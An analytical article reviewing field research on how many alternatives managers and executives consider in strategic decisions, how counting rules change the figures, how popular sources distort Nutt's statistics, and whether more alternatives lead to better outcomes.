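# How Few Alternatives Executives Consider in Strategic Decisions, and What This Means When AI Drafts Them

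## What counts as an alternative in a strategic decision?

Managers making large decisions for their organizations often weigh only one or two courses of action, according to field studies going back to the 1970s. Decisions in which they weigh more tend to turn out better.

Both findings come from research on organizational decision making. Researchers in this field interview managers and read company records to reconstruct how a firm, hospital or government agency decided on something such as a merger or a new computer system. Paul Nutt, a management professor at Ohio State University, collected much of the evidence on alternatives. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions in medium to large organizations in the United States and Canada and reported that half failed. He traced the failures partly to managers who limited the search for alternatives.

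An alternative is a course of action that the decision makers consider. This definition leaves open whether doing nothing is an alternative, whether two versions of one plan count as one alternative or two, and how much thought an option must get to count as considered. Researchers who answer these questions differently can count different numbers of alternatives in the same decision.

### Strategic decisions

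*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), an influential study of 25 decision processes, defines a decision as a specific commitment to action, usually a commitment of resources. Mintzberg and colleagues call a decision strategic if it is important for the actions taken, the resources committed or the precedents set, and unstructured if the organization has not met it in quite the same form before and has no ready set of responses. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, add that strategic decisions are expensive, often hard to reverse, and rarely have one best solution. They cite a group of studies at Bradford in England as evidence that an organization has between five and seven such decisions under way at any one time.

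The word "strategic" is still loosely defined. A textbook chapter, *Defining Strategic Decisions*, objects that importance is subjective unless defined, and points to a 2018 definition by Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger based on sharp trade-offs. Nutt and Wilson complain that many decisions treated as strategic in the literature are merely costly.

The lack of a known solution is the part of the definition that matters most for counting alternatives. A manager replacing a delivery van can read the alternatives off a dealer's list, but when executives are deciding whether to leave a market, somebody has to construct the list, and its length depends on how much work they put into it. *Two Faces of Search*, a paper on how organizations look for and judge alternatives, treats the need to construct alternatives as one of two basic differences between behavioral theories of choice and traditional economic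 models, the other being that people evaluate alternatives imperfectly.

### Four places to count

Mintzberg and colleagues divided the work on a decision into three phases: identification, development and selection. Managers first recognize a problem or an opportunity, then find or design possible responses, and then choose, dropping alternatives along the way.

Suppose a manufacturer has a plant that loses money. The operations staff think of five things to do with it besides leaving it alone: close it, sell it, retool it for another product, share it with a partner firm, or drop the night shift. They develop two of these, closure and sale, with a budget and a timetable for each. The sale looks weak, so the operations director formally presents only closure to the executive committee. A researcher will record five alternatives when counting those the staff thought of, two when counting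 those they developed, and one when counting those presented. The number seriously compared depends on what the committee does with the proposal, since a comparison needs at least two courses of action judged on the same criteria.

Policy analysts face the same problem on a larger scale. RAND's *The generation and screening of alternatives in policy analysis* points out that large policy studies generally involve too many alternatives to examine each one. Counting the alternatives before screening will give a much higher number than counting them afterward, even though the search was equally thorough.

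Some decisions skip stages. Nutt (1986), in *The Conduct of Decision Making*, used five stages (formulation, concept development, detailing, evaluation and installation) and sorted his cases by the stages that executives went through. Only the 15 percent of cases in which the organization tried to create a new solution had any activity in concept development, the stage where managers identify alternatives to pursue. In another 7 percent, the executive sensed a need, asked trusted colleagues for ideas and adopted a workable one without evaluating it, so there was no evaluation stage at which to count alternatives.

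In a further 30 percent of Nutt's cases, the organization searched for a ready-made solution from vendors or consultants, sometimes through competitive bids. Four bids for the same computer system count as four alternatives when the organization is choosing whom to hire, but as closer to one when it is deciding what to do about its records.

### One meeting, three counts

The executive committee meets to discuss the plant. The operations director's paper proposes closing it by December, and an appendix sets out a closure over two years. The finance director asks what would happen if the firm kept the plant running, and reads out last year's loss. The committee approves closure by December.

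The number of alternatives depends on whether the count includes the status quo, meaning what continues if the committee adopts no proposal. It also depends on whether variants, here the two timetables, count separately.

| Status quo | Variants | What the researcher counts | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Merged | Closure | 1 |
| Included | Merged | Closure; keeping the plant open | 2 |
| Left out | Separate | Closure by December; closure over two years | 2 |
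| Included | Separate | Both closures; keeping the plant open | 3 |

Two of the rules give the same number for different reasons, so even studies that agree on a figure may be describing different things.

There is a fair case for counting the status quo as an alternative, because keeping the plant open is an option the committee has, with its own costs and benefits. But almost every decision has a status quo, so always counting it would add one to nearly every total without showing that anyone searched for alternatives. Sometimes the status quo is not even available, for instance if the plant's lease ends in December. A sensible compromise is to count it only when somebody has worked out what continuing would cost and bring in, which takes more than reporting last year's loss.

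One workable test of whether two variants are separate alternatives is whether the same objection would rule out both. If closure would mean losing the firm's only trained welders, that objection rules out both timetables for closure, but it might not rule out a sale to a buyer who keeps the staff. By this test, the two closures are one alternative. Executives who consider only those two are making a whether-or-not decision, in which they accept or reject one proposal without comparing it with a rival.

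Popular accounts tend to omit these distinctions. *How to make better decisions*, a post on the blog Memex, credits Nutt with the finding that leadership teams consider "exactly one" alternative in 70 percent of important strategic decisions. That could describe a committee that carefully weighed one proposal against carrying on as before, or one that never considered carrying on as before. The advice to "add a second alternative" is also ambiguous, since it could mean spending ten minutes on the status quo or doing the far greater work of developing a rival proposal.

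### Satisficing and agenda control

Traditional economic theory assumed that people know their alternatives and pick the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon distinguished all the courses of action open to a person from the smaller set that the person actually considers. Someone who picks the best option in the smaller set may still miss a much better one in the larger set.

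Simon also described a way of choosing that keeps the smaller set small. In his example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time and the owner must accept or reject each before seeing the next, an owner who takes the first offer to reach $15,000 never learns whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon gave the general rule that the chooser forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to find, then stops searching and chooses the first one that meets it. He called this satisficing. With experience, aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

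In principle, a chooser could be more exact by searching until finding the next alternative would take more effort than it was likely to be worth. Simon replied that this requires estimating the effort and benefits of further search in a situation already too complicated to work out in full. Satisficing needs only a standard and a way to tell whether an alternative meets it.

In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the chooser can put probabilities on the outcomes, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. Most strategic decisions look more like decisions under uncertainty, so a short list of alternatives doesn't prove that the executives were careless, though they may still have missed a better option.

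Satisficing also makes alternatives harder to count. A homeowner who turns down three offers and takes the fourth has considered four alternatives but never had two to choose between at once. Suppose the manufacturer had rejected a buyer's offer for the plant in March and approved closure in June. A researcher who interviewed the executives a year later might well record two alternatives, even though the executives made two whether-or-not decisions, one after the other.

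The drafter decides what goes into the paper that executives read, and may be a manager, a planning unit, a consulting firm or an AI system. Agenda control is the influence a drafter gains over an outcome by deciding which alternatives reach the person who chooses. The operations director exercised it by leaving out the sale. A drafter can exercise it without scheming. In his Nobel lecture, Simon recalled a study he did with a colleague, Dearborn, of how businessmen read the same company case. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization. People who see different problems will probably draft different lists of alternatives. Simon added that self-interest and "power drives" can also shape how a decision maker formulates goals.

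### Can a researcher find the decision?

All these rules for counting alternatives assume that there was a decision with clear boundaries. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues dispute this in *Opening up Decision Making* (1995). Researchers usually start from an action, such as a purchase or an acquisition, assume that someone decided on it, and work back to the moment of choice. Langley and her colleagues argue that often no such moment exists, or that it left no trace. Mintzberg was criticizing his own earlier work as well as other researchers'.

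They give the example of a company that announces a decision to build a factory. A researcher finds a board minute that records the decision, but the owner-president may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site. The minute also doesn't show what she decided, which could be anything from a choice of site to a major commitment to expand in the market. They quote an executive of General Motors: "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." The executive explained that at GM's committee meetings, someone usually summed up a developing position and the others nodded.

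To count the alternatives in a decision, we need to know when the decision began and ended, and neither is clear in the factory case. There was one proposal at the board meeting, but in the months before the site visit there may have been several, or none that anyone would have called a proposal.

The count depends on the scope of the question as much as on the dates. Large decisions break down into smaller ones, which Langley and colleagues call nesting. A firm might compare four sites for a factory without ever having compared the factory with anything else. The count is four if the question is where to build and one if it is whether to build. Decisions also recur. The chemical company du Pont considered and rejected a structure of separate divisions three times before adopting it in 1921. That could be four whether-or-not decisions about the same proposal, or a single decision that took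 years. Some actions build up from thousands of small steps. Langley and colleagues repeat a story about a large car company whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. If nobody had, there was no list of alternatives to count.

Researchers also favor decisions that leave written records, and so they favor formal, bureaucratic organizations. Langley and colleagues observe that the "strategic" decision studied most often in the literature was the purchase of data-processing equipment.

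Memory is a further difficulty. For his 1986 paper, Nutt had two executives in each case describe the activities in order. He fitted their accounts to his stages and met both executives again to settle any differences. The whole process took about 20 hours per case. It guards reasonably well against one person's poor recall, but less well against a tidy story that both executives have come to believe. Langley and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Schwenk that people remember events as more logical and sequential than they were. Nutt and Wilson similarly concede that a researcher who looks for a process with steps will see one. They still prefer to study whole decisions, because looking only at the final comparison leaves out how the alternatives got there.

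The objection weakens absolute numbers more than comparisons. A finding that executives consider one alternative per decision depends heavily on where the researcher drew the boundaries. If the researcher drew them the same way in every case, a finding that cases with three alternatives went better than cases with one may still be meaningful. But the comparison becomes unreliable if memories shift with the outcome, and they might, because a manager looking back on a failure has some reason to remember having had no choice.

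Langley and colleagues prefer that researchers identify an issue early, from meeting agendas and files, and follow it before anyone knows how it will end. They cite one study that took 15 months of observation and interviews. They say researchers usually conducted two to ten interviews per decision, after the event.

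## How many alternatives do executives consider?

Executives usually consider one alternative, according to Nutt, the researcher with the most cases. In his 1999 paper, based on 356 cases, he reported that managers used multiple options in less than 20 percent of their decisions. Researchers with smaller samples have mostly counted between two and four alternatives per decision. The findings differ partly because researchers used different counting rules and partly because they studied different kinds of managers and decisions.

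Nearly all the counts come from researchers asking people afterward how they reached a decision, a method that Langley and colleagues criticized. Writers on management repeat Nutt's numbers far more often than anyone else's, so his version of the method is worth following step by step.

### How Nutt collected his cases

Nutt started with a top executive, who suggested a current decision and provided documents about it. Nutt then recruited the manager responsible for the decision and two others who knew it well and had to carry it out. In most cases the executive suggested one of his or her own decisions and became the main informant.

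Nutt interviewed the decision maker and one of the two colleagues separately, asking each to describe the steps in order. He wrote a summary and revised it with both of them until it matched what they remembered. In a later interview, he asked the decision maker to amend the summary where it conflicted with the documents or the colleague's account. If the accounts still disagreed, or had too little detail to show what had happened, he dropped the case. The two colleagues, rather than the decision maker, told him whether the organization had put the decision to use, and he checked again two years later.

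In his 1986 paper, Nutt called an earlier form of this procedure "process reconstruction". He fitted every case to two templates. The first was a grid that crossed his five stages, from formulation to installation, with three kinds of step: search, synthesis and analysis. In the formulation stage, for example, search meant discovering a need, synthesis meant reconciling it with other needs, and analysis meant ranking them. The second traced the interactions between the staff who developed a proposal and the managers who decided on it. After seven years he had 73 usable cases on the first template and 84 on the second, with about fifty more still to classify.

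Nutt classified the cases by summarizing each on one page and sorting the pages by similarity of steps until the piles seemed not to overlap. He wrote a code on the back of each page and sorted again. When a page landed in a different pile, he changed the categories or added one. For the 1999 paper, his repeated sorts eventually agreed completely, and a colleague's sort agreed with his 90 percent of the time.

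Those checks are good evidence that a second researcher would classify the managers' approaches the same way, for example as copying a competitor or asking vendors for bids. Nutt gives no such check for the number of options in each decision, and he doesn't say in the 1999 paper whether keeping things as they were counted as an option.

The number of options is also harder to reconstruct than the type of process. A manager will probably remember that the firm asked for bids, but two interviews and a written summary are unlikely to capture an idea that somebody raised and dropped the same afternoon. Excluding cases with conflicting accounts may lower the count further, since people who backed rival proposals seem especially likely to remember the decision differently.

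### What managers did in the 356 decisions

Nutt sorted the decisions by how they began. In 131 of them, managers started from a ready-made idea. In another 92, they analyzed a problem and inferred a remedy. In these 223 decisions, 63 percent of the total, managers took up an existing solution and, by Nutt's account, considered no other.

One of these cases involved a manufacturer of air conditioners. Another company offered it a license to sell a solar heat pump if it would develop a key part, the heat wheel. The manufacturer spent eight years looking for a material that would make the wheel work. The chief executive never tried to design a pump without the wheel or to find a better way of heating and cooling homes, so the decision had only one alternative, regardless of how many materials the engineers tested.

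In the remaining 133 decisions, managers first set an objective, or showed that performance fell short of what comparable organizations achieved, and only then looked for options. They copied the practice of a single organization in 25 decisions and combined the practices of several in 21. They searched once among vendors or consultants in 34 decisions and searched repeatedly in 9. In the other 44, they had a solution designed.

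These categories limit how many decisions could have had several options. If the 223 had one each, at most 133 of the 356, or 37 percent, had more. In 25 of those 133, managers copied a single organization, which leaves at most 108, or 30 percent of all the decisions. Nutt's "less than 20 percent" means no more than 71 decisions, so at least 37 of the 108 searches, designs and combined solutions must also have involved only one option.

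That is plausible, because a search can easily end with one candidate. In his 1986 cases, Nutt found that some executives cut the search short because they thought they already had clear standards for judging a vendor's idea. In two-thirds of those short searches, they used a single contractor with no competing bids. Managers who combine several hospitals' practices into one plan can also end up with only that plan to vote on.

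In *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, Nutt (1998) studied 317 strategic decisions and measured their complexity by the number of alternatives, the number of criteria, and how hard the managers found the evaluation.

### The 29 percent figure

Most people hear a different statistic, that only 29 percent of decisions involved more than one alternative. *Book review*, a review of Chip and Dan Heath's *Decisive*, attributes it to a 1993 study by Nutt.

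Nutt published at least two papers on organizational decision making in 1993. *The Formulation Processes and Tactics Used in Organizational Decision Making* (Nutt, 1993) examined 163 decisions to see how managers work out what a decision is about. *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (Nutt, 1993) examined 168 decisions to see where the options come from. Given its subject, the second paper is more likely to be the source of the 29 percent figure, but neither abstract contains it. The figure has spread mainly through secondary sources.

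The sources differ on what the 29 percent is a percentage of. *The problem of decision choice* (2019), a blog post for investors, applies the figure to organizational decisions. The review of *Decisive* applies it to teams, and strategy+business' *Smarter Executive Decision Making Is Within Reach* applies it to organizations "when making important strategic decisions".

Other sources give the inverse figure, the share of decisions in which only one alternative was considered. IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* reports that decision makers considered just one alternative in seven out of ten cases. Chip Heath told McKinsey Quarterly that leadership teams consider "exactly one" alternative in 70 percent of all important strategic decisions. The Memex post adopted this wording, and McKinsey (2022) was still circulating it in May of that year.

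These small changes add up. Replacing a percentage of decisions with a percentage of organizations makes a frequency sound like a fixed habit, as if seven in ten organizations never looked at a second option. Heath's "all important strategic decisions" extends one researcher's sample to every organization. And if 29 percent of decisions had more than one alternative, the other 71 percent had at most one. Saying they had "exactly one" requires checking that none had zero, as would happen if an organization drifted into a course of action without any proposal.

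According to the investors' blog, people looked for options beyond those available at the outset in only 15 percent of Nutt's cases. The blog takes both this number and the 29 percent from Steven Johnson's book *Farsighted*. The 15 percent matches the proportion of cases in Nutt's 1986 paper in which the organization tried to create a new solution. If that is the source, the two numbers come from different papers and measure different things. For example, a firm that compares four vendors' systems considers four alternatives without creating a new one.

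The 29 percent is also higher than the "less than 20 percent" reported in 1999. Nutt lists the 168-decision paper among the studies behind his 1999 conclusions. If all 168 decisions were among the 356 in the 1999 pool, about 49 of them had more than one alternative. To keep the total below 20 percent, at most 22 of the other 188 decisions, or 12 percent, could have had more than one.

Either the other decisions were very different or Nutt used a stricter rule in 1999. The wording suggests a stricter rule, because people who repeat the 29 percent figure write about alternatives that managers "considered", while Nutt in 1999 wrote about options that managers "used" or "developed". An executive can consider an option in a few minutes, but developing one takes staff time and usually money.

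### Counts by other researchers

Mintzberg and colleagues studied 25 decision processes in 1976. Later accounts of the study describe how managers arrived at a solution but don't give the number of alternatives they considered. According to a summary on the blog Profitmails, managers who needed a custom-made solution built it gradually by trial and error, and by the time they had to choose, they were mostly evaluating the one alternative that seemed feasible. *Strategic decision making*, a comparison of decision models, reports that Mintzberg and his colleagues thought most models and research focused too much on the choice among alternatives, which they called "window dressing".

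*Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (Gemunden and Hauschildt, 1985) studied a single company. According to nishio's summary in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, the company had 1,380 employees, and its management made 83 decisions in a year and a half. Management considered two to four options for each decision, and only four decisions had as many as four.

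Heath described what appears to be the same study to McKinsey Quarterly, but said it compared decisions with one alternative to decisions with two. In nishio's summary, it compared decisions with two alternatives to decisions with three. The two accounts are consistent if nishio's counts rejecting the proposal as an alternative and Heath's does not. On Heath's count, the range would then be one to three.

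*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined ten decisions in eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985. Eisenhardt asked each chief executive to name several recent or current major decisions. The researchers chose those that had high stakes, affected the firm's strategic position, involved many departments and were typical of how the firm made decisions. They then interviewed all 53 members of the top management teams, asking about facts and events rather than interpretations.

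Eisenhardt recorded each distinct alternative that any of these people mentioned. Six of the decisions had two alternatives, two had three, and two had four.

*An empirical taxonomy of IS decision-making processes* (Boonstra, 2004) covers 20 decisions to invest in information systems. Teams of experienced managers studied the decisions between 1999 and 2001 as part of a management degree, conducting about six interviews per case. For eleven of the decisions, Boonstra lists two to five options that the organization searched for or screened, with an average of 3.4. He lists none for the other nine.

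| Study | Sample | Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintzberg and colleagues, 1976 | 25 decision processes | No numerical rule in later accounts | One feasible alternative for custom-made solutions |
| Gemunden and Hauschildt, 1985 | 83 decisions in one company | Options per decision, probably including rejection | Two to four; four options in only four decisions |
| Eisenhardt, 1989 | 10 decisions in eight microcomputer firms | Every distinct alternative that any interviewee mentioned; includes the status quo in two decisions | Two to four; average 2.6 |
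| Nutt, 1993, as others report it | 168 decisions | Alternatives "considered"; status quo unclear | More than one in 29 percent |
| Nutt, 1999 | 356 decisions | Options "used" or "developed"; status quo unclear | More than one in less than 20 percent |
| Boonstra, 2004 | 20 information-system decisions | Options searched for or screened; status quo unclear | Two to five in 11 decisions; no number for 9 |

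All of these decisions are more than twenty years old. Counts made after 2010 are very rare, and none of the widely quoted figures comes from one. Surveys of executives usually cover other topics. McKinsey's *Flaws in strategic decision making* surveyed executives about a single recent strategic decision, including whether dissenters were allowed to speak and whether anyone looked for evidence against the plan, but the published results don't include the number of alternatives. When McKinsey repeated the 70 percent figure in 2022, the decisions behind it were probably at least 29 years old. There is little evidence on whether executives now consider more alternatives than their predecessors did.

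### Why the counts differ

Counts of alternatives for the same decision can differ widely just because the counting rules differ. For the loss-making plant in the previous section, Eisenhardt's rule would give at least five alternatives, while counting only developed options would give two.

The count also depends on whether alternatives considered at different times are counted together. At a firm Eisenhardt calls Alpha, the top team considered only one new product for almost a year, and the chief executive worked on it alone. When he presented it, the whole team opposed it. They considered a second product only after that. Eisenhardt records two alternatives for Alpha, though the executives never considered both at once. The same is true of two other firms in her sample.

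Her average falls from 2.6 to 2.1 alternatives per decision when the count leaves out the status quo and includes only alternatives that were open at the same time. Three of the ten decisions then drop to a single alternative, but the other seven still have at least two, compared with fewer than one in five of Nutt's. The counting rule explains some of the difference between the two researchers' results, but probably not most of it.

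The number of interviews probably explains some of the remaining difference. Eisenhardt's team interviewed between five and nine people at each firm, and under her rule each additional person could raise the count but not lower it. Nutt based his account of each decision on two people and revised it until they agreed. Eisenhardt also chose decisions that involved as many departments as possible, which gives more people a reason to propose an alternative.

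Decisions also differ in whether the organization could buy its solution ready-made. Boonstra gives the number of options for every decision about a ready-made or modified system, but for only one of the ten decisions about custom-built systems. This fits the pattern in the 1976 study, in which managers designing their own solution ended up with only one. A missing number doesn't prove that there was only one alternative, though. One of the nine decisions without a number was about a municipality's website for dealing with residents, which took more than four years and grew out of a series of small decisions with no master plan. Its options would be hard to separate and count.

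The cases that do give a number of options are also hard to interpret. A doctors' practice compared four electronic prescription packages, but the national association of general practitioners had urged it to adopt such a system, following an agreement with the health ministry. Boonstra notes that the doctors were choosing which system to install, not whether to install one. His table lists two options for a government agency that introduced Microsoft Office, but he writes that the agency saw the step as necessary and without real alternatives.

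Managers tend to consider more alternatives when they buy an existing product than when they devise their own solution, because vendors supply the options. A sample with many equipment purchases could therefore make managers look more thorough than they are when they face a problem with no known solution.

Even the higher counts are low. Only one of the decisions Boonstra studied reached five options, and none of those studied by Eisenhardt or by Gemunden and Hauschildt had more than four.

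### Were they executives, and was it strategy?

Heath applies the finding to leadership teams making important strategic decisions, but Nutt describes his 356 cases as the sorts of decisions that managers face "day-to-day". Executives such as chief executives and chief financial officers made up 65 percent of the participants, and the other 35 percent were middle managers.

About 60 percent of the decisions concerned technology, internal operations, control systems or personnel policy, such as scheduling an operating room, changing a bonus policy or choosing a simulator for radiation treatment. Another 10 percent were reorganizations, a category that includes mergers, and 4 percent were about markets, such as pricing and advertising. Most of the rest were about services and products, and some of those would be strategic by almost any definition, such as a hospital's decision to start offering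 open-heart surgery.

Only 35 percent of the cases in Nutt's table come from for-profit firms, while 41 percent come from private nonprofits and 23 percent from public agencies. His text, however, puts for-profit firms at about half. Many of the examples he lists are hospitals.

Nutt answers this kind of worry by saying that his results vary little between types of decision and organization. If that includes the number of options, the mix of cases doesn't matter much. But he doesn't report the number separately for executives and middle managers, or for mergers and equipment purchases, and it isn't obvious which would be higher. A middle manager can get four quotes for a machine in a week, while a chief executive who wants to merge may find only one willing partner. But a chief executive can consider selling a division, which its middle managers have no authority to propose.

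Nutt's sample may also have too many decisions with a single option, because his contacts chose the decisions, and most of them chose one they had made themselves. An executive's own decision is probably more likely to have started with that executive's favorite idea than a decision that several departments fought over. The contacts don't seem to have hidden their failures, since half the decisions failed.

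The ten decisions Eisenhardt studied are much closer to what people usually mean by strategy. Executives were deciding whether to form an alliance, change the firm's direction or launch a new product, and she interviewed the whole top team each time. But all eight firms made microcomputers, while that industry was changing unusually fast, and the largest had about 500 employees. Gemunden and Hauschildt also studied top managers, but at a single company. The samples that best match the popular claim about executives are therefore small or narrow. In both, executives usually had at least two options, if rejecting a proposal counts as one.

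## Do decisions with more alternatives turn out better?

In the few field studies that made the comparison, decisions with several alternatives turned out better than decisions with one. In Nutt's 356 decisions, the success rate was 70 percent when managers developed multiple options and 56 percent when they didn't. His definition of success is unusual, though, and none of the field studies shows that the extra alternatives caused the better results. Experiments provide better evidence of causation, but most tested something other than simply adding an alternative.

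### What Nutt counted as a success

Nutt judged decisions mainly by whether the organization put them to use and kept using them. Sustained use means the decision was still in use after two years, and full use means all of it was. A new information system failed if the staff kept working with the old one. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it.

A harmful merger can pass Nutt's test for sustained use. Quaker Oats announced in November 1994 that it would buy the drinks company Snapple, and Quaker's shares fell 10 percent that day. In March 1997 it agreed to sell Snapple for $300 million. *Decisive* (Heath and Heath, 2013) cites an assessment that Quaker paid a billion dollars too much. The deal would still pass the test, because Quaker completed the purchase and owned Snapple for more than two years.

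Nutt's test can also wrongly class a decision as a failure. If a hospital opens a clinic, finds after a year that patients don't need it and closes it, the decision to open it counts as a failure, although closing it may have been the best thing to do.

Nutt only partly answers this question, because he doesn't compare how colleagues rated decisions with one option and decisions with several. He asked the two colleagues who had helped carry out each decision to evaluate it, and the decisions they valued more were also more likely to stay in use. But people who have spent months putting a plan into practice aren't neutral judges of it.

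Nutt also doesn't say which measure of success he used for the 56 and 70 percent figures. It can't be full use, because only half of his decisions were still in full use after two years, and groups with rates of 56 and 70 percent can't average 50. It is probably sustained use, which was 62 percent overall. An Ohio State University news release on another of Nutt's studies used a third measure and reported that managers never put 37 percent of their decisions to use. In *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt suspects that the true failure rate is higher than he found, because organizations tend to cover up failures the public doesn't notice.

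The difference of 14 percentage points is also uncertain. At most 71 of the 356 decisions had multiple options. With 71, the usual margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true difference could be from 2 to 26 points. With only 50, the range would start at about zero. These ranges assume a random sample, but Nutt's contacts picked the decisions.

### Where 52 and 32 percent come from

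Popular writers usually quote a larger difference. *How more options can help make better decisions faster*, a blog post, gives failure rates of 52 percent for decisions with one option and 32 percent for decisions with several. In their notes, Heath and Heath trace this comparison to a table in Nutt's 1993 paper on 168 decisions, the likely source of the 29 percent figure.

The 1993 paper measured success by a decision's merit, the time it took to develop, whether the organization adopted it at first, and whether it stayed adopted. The blog post describes the failures as long-term, which fits the last measure best. If the 52 percent figure is based on that measure, it again counts decisions that organizations didn't keep using, and some of them may have been good ideas.

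Stated as success rates, the 1993 figures are 48 percent with one alternative and 68 percent with several. Nutt's 1999 figures are 56 and 70 percent. Only about 49 of the 1993 decisions had several alternatives, so the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 16 points either way. A true difference of 10 or 15 points would fit both papers. The papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations, however, because Nutt probably included the earlier cases in the later pool.

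### One German company, eight years later

The most dramatic result comes from Gemunden and Hauschildt, who asked the managers of a medium-sized German technology firm to judge 83 of their own decisions. The managers did this in four sessions of four hours each, eight years after the decisions according to nishio, or ten according to Chip Heath. They rated 26 percent of the decisions very good, 40 percent satisfactory and 34 percent poor, which Heath and Heath take as a sign that they were hard on themselves.

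Decisions with more alternatives got much better ratings. In nishio's summary, the odds that a decision was rated very good were 16.7 times higher with three alternatives than with two, and the odds that it was rated at least satisfactory were 7.7 times higher. Heath told McKinsey Quarterly that the percentage of "hits" was six times higher with two alternatives than with one.

Six and 16.7 may well describe the same data, the first as a ratio of percentages and the second as a ratio of odds. The odds are the number of very good decisions divided by the number of all the others, and they grow faster than the percentage does. If 11 percent of the decisions in one group were very good and 68 percent in the other, the percentage would be about six times as high in the second group, and the odds about 17 times as high.

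The two and three options that nishio reports probably include rejection and so correspond to Heath's one and two alternatives. Otherwise this management team would have made 83 decisions without ever voting on a proposal with no rival, which would make it very different from the managers in other studies.

On that reading, Gemunden and Hauschildt compared decisions about whether to accept a single proposal with choices between two proposals. Their result is about the value of adding a second proposal, and it provides little evidence on whether three are better than two.

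Four of the decisions had four options, and the managers rated them lower than those with three. Gemunden and Hauschildt suggested that more options may not always be better. But all four decisions concerned highly complex problems, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of the extra option from the difficulty of the problem. Choice overload also seems an unlikely explanation. Most experiments on it compare four to six products with 20 or 30, and Heath and Heath cite a review of more than 50 papers in which even the longer lists did not reliably make people less satisfied or less willing to choose.

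The effect is large, but it comes from one management team. The team's 83 decisions involved the same people, products and market conditions, so they were not independent tests. If one division usually proposed only one option per decision and its market collapsed, many single-option decisions would turn out badly for reasons unrelated to the number of alternatives.

### Fast and slow firms

Eisenhardt mainly studied how executives decide quickly. She timed each of the ten decisions from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Four of the eight microcomputer firms were fast, averaging 2.8 months, and the other four were slow, averaging 14 months.

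Eisenhardt found that the fast firms considered more alternatives than the slow ones, although earlier researchers had generally assumed that considering more takes longer. The fast firms considered two to four alternatives per decision, and the slow firms considered two every time.

The fast firms also considered their alternatives at the same time. A firm she calls Zap needed cash, and it looked into bank loans, venture capital and going public while it negotiated with several possible partners for an alliance. When its first-choice partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second. The decision took three months. At a slow firm, Presidential, executives spent nine months on one new product. When that option failed, they had no alternative ready and needed another five months to find one.

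Eisenhardt argues that executives who compare several alternatives have a fallback and see each one's strengths and weaknesses more easily, and that they get less attached to any single alternative and can drop it sooner after bad news. The fast teams spent less time on each alternative, while some of the slow teams spent most of a year analyzing just one.

Two of her firms don't fit the pattern well. Triumph chose a new product from only two alternatives and took six weeks. Omicron also considered two alternatives at the same time in each of its decisions, but took a year to decide whether to change its strategy and six more months to choose a new one. Something other than the number and timing of the alternatives must explain the difference.

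The fast firms did better afterward. Forefront's sales tripled in the year after the study and Promise's rose by 500 percent, while Presidential's fell by 30 percent and Neutron went bankrupt. Omicron got a new chief executive who made decisions faster, and in his first year its sales grew by half and it became profitable. Because these results came after the decisions, and Triumph and Promise were both struggling when Eisenhardt studied them, it is harder to argue that firms considered more alternatives because success gave them more time.

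Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous". The fast firms differed from the slow ones in at least four other ways: their executives followed up-to-date operating figures, the chief executive had an experienced adviser, the team settled disagreements instead of waiting for them to pass, and it tied big decisions to budgets and schedules. Eight firms are too few to show which habits mattered. Eisenhardt also developed her conclusions by studying these firms, so the conclusions needed testing on others.

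*Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts* (Judge and Miller, 1991) covered biotechnology firms, hospitals and textile companies. Organizations that considered more alternatives at the same time made faster decisions in all three settings. But faster decisions went with better performance only in biotechnology, the fast-changing setting. A textile company may therefore gain little from the speed that comes with considering several alternatives, though doing so could still lead it to a better choice.

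### Did the alternatives cause the better results?

*Making great decisions* (Heath and Sibony, 2013) tells executives in a summary box that adding just one alternative makes a very good decision six times more likely. But Gemunden and Hauschildt compared decisions that already had different numbers of alternatives. Those decisions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that adding an alternative would improve a decision.

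Executives who run decisions well may look for more alternatives and also do other things that lead to success. Nutt's data show how much success rates can differ with those other practices. The first four rows below divide all 356 decisions by how they began, and the last five divide the 133 in which managers went on to look for options.

| What managers did | Decisions | Sustained use | Full use |
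|---|---|---|---|
| Started from an idea | 131 | 56% | 42% |
| Analyzed a problem | 92 | 55% | 44% |
| Set an objective | 107 | 70% | 58% |
| Showed a shortfall against comparable organizations | 26 | 96% | 92% |
| Copied one organization | 25 | 59% | 59% |
| Combined the practices of several | 21 | 71% | 78% |
| Searched once among vendors or consultants | 34 | 63% | 51% |
| Searched repeatedly | 9 | 100% | 100% |
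| Had a solution designed | 44 | 63% | 53% |

Managers who started from an idea had a sustained-use rate of 56 percent, compared with 70 percent for those who set an objective. Nutt gives the same two percentages for decisions without and with multiple options. The match may be a coincidence, but decisions that start from an objective overlap heavily with those that have multiple options. A manager who says "cut labor costs by a tenth" invites several proposals, while one who says "buy this machine" has already supplied the only one. Setting an objective might also help in other ways, such as by making the decision's purpose clear to everyone.

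The table allows a rough check on whether having several options helped once managers had said what they wanted. Every decision with several options must be among the 133 in which managers looked for options. Based on the rates for objectives and shortfalls, about 75 percent of those 133 were still in use after two years, compared with 70 percent of the decisions with several options. On these figures, having several options did not help.

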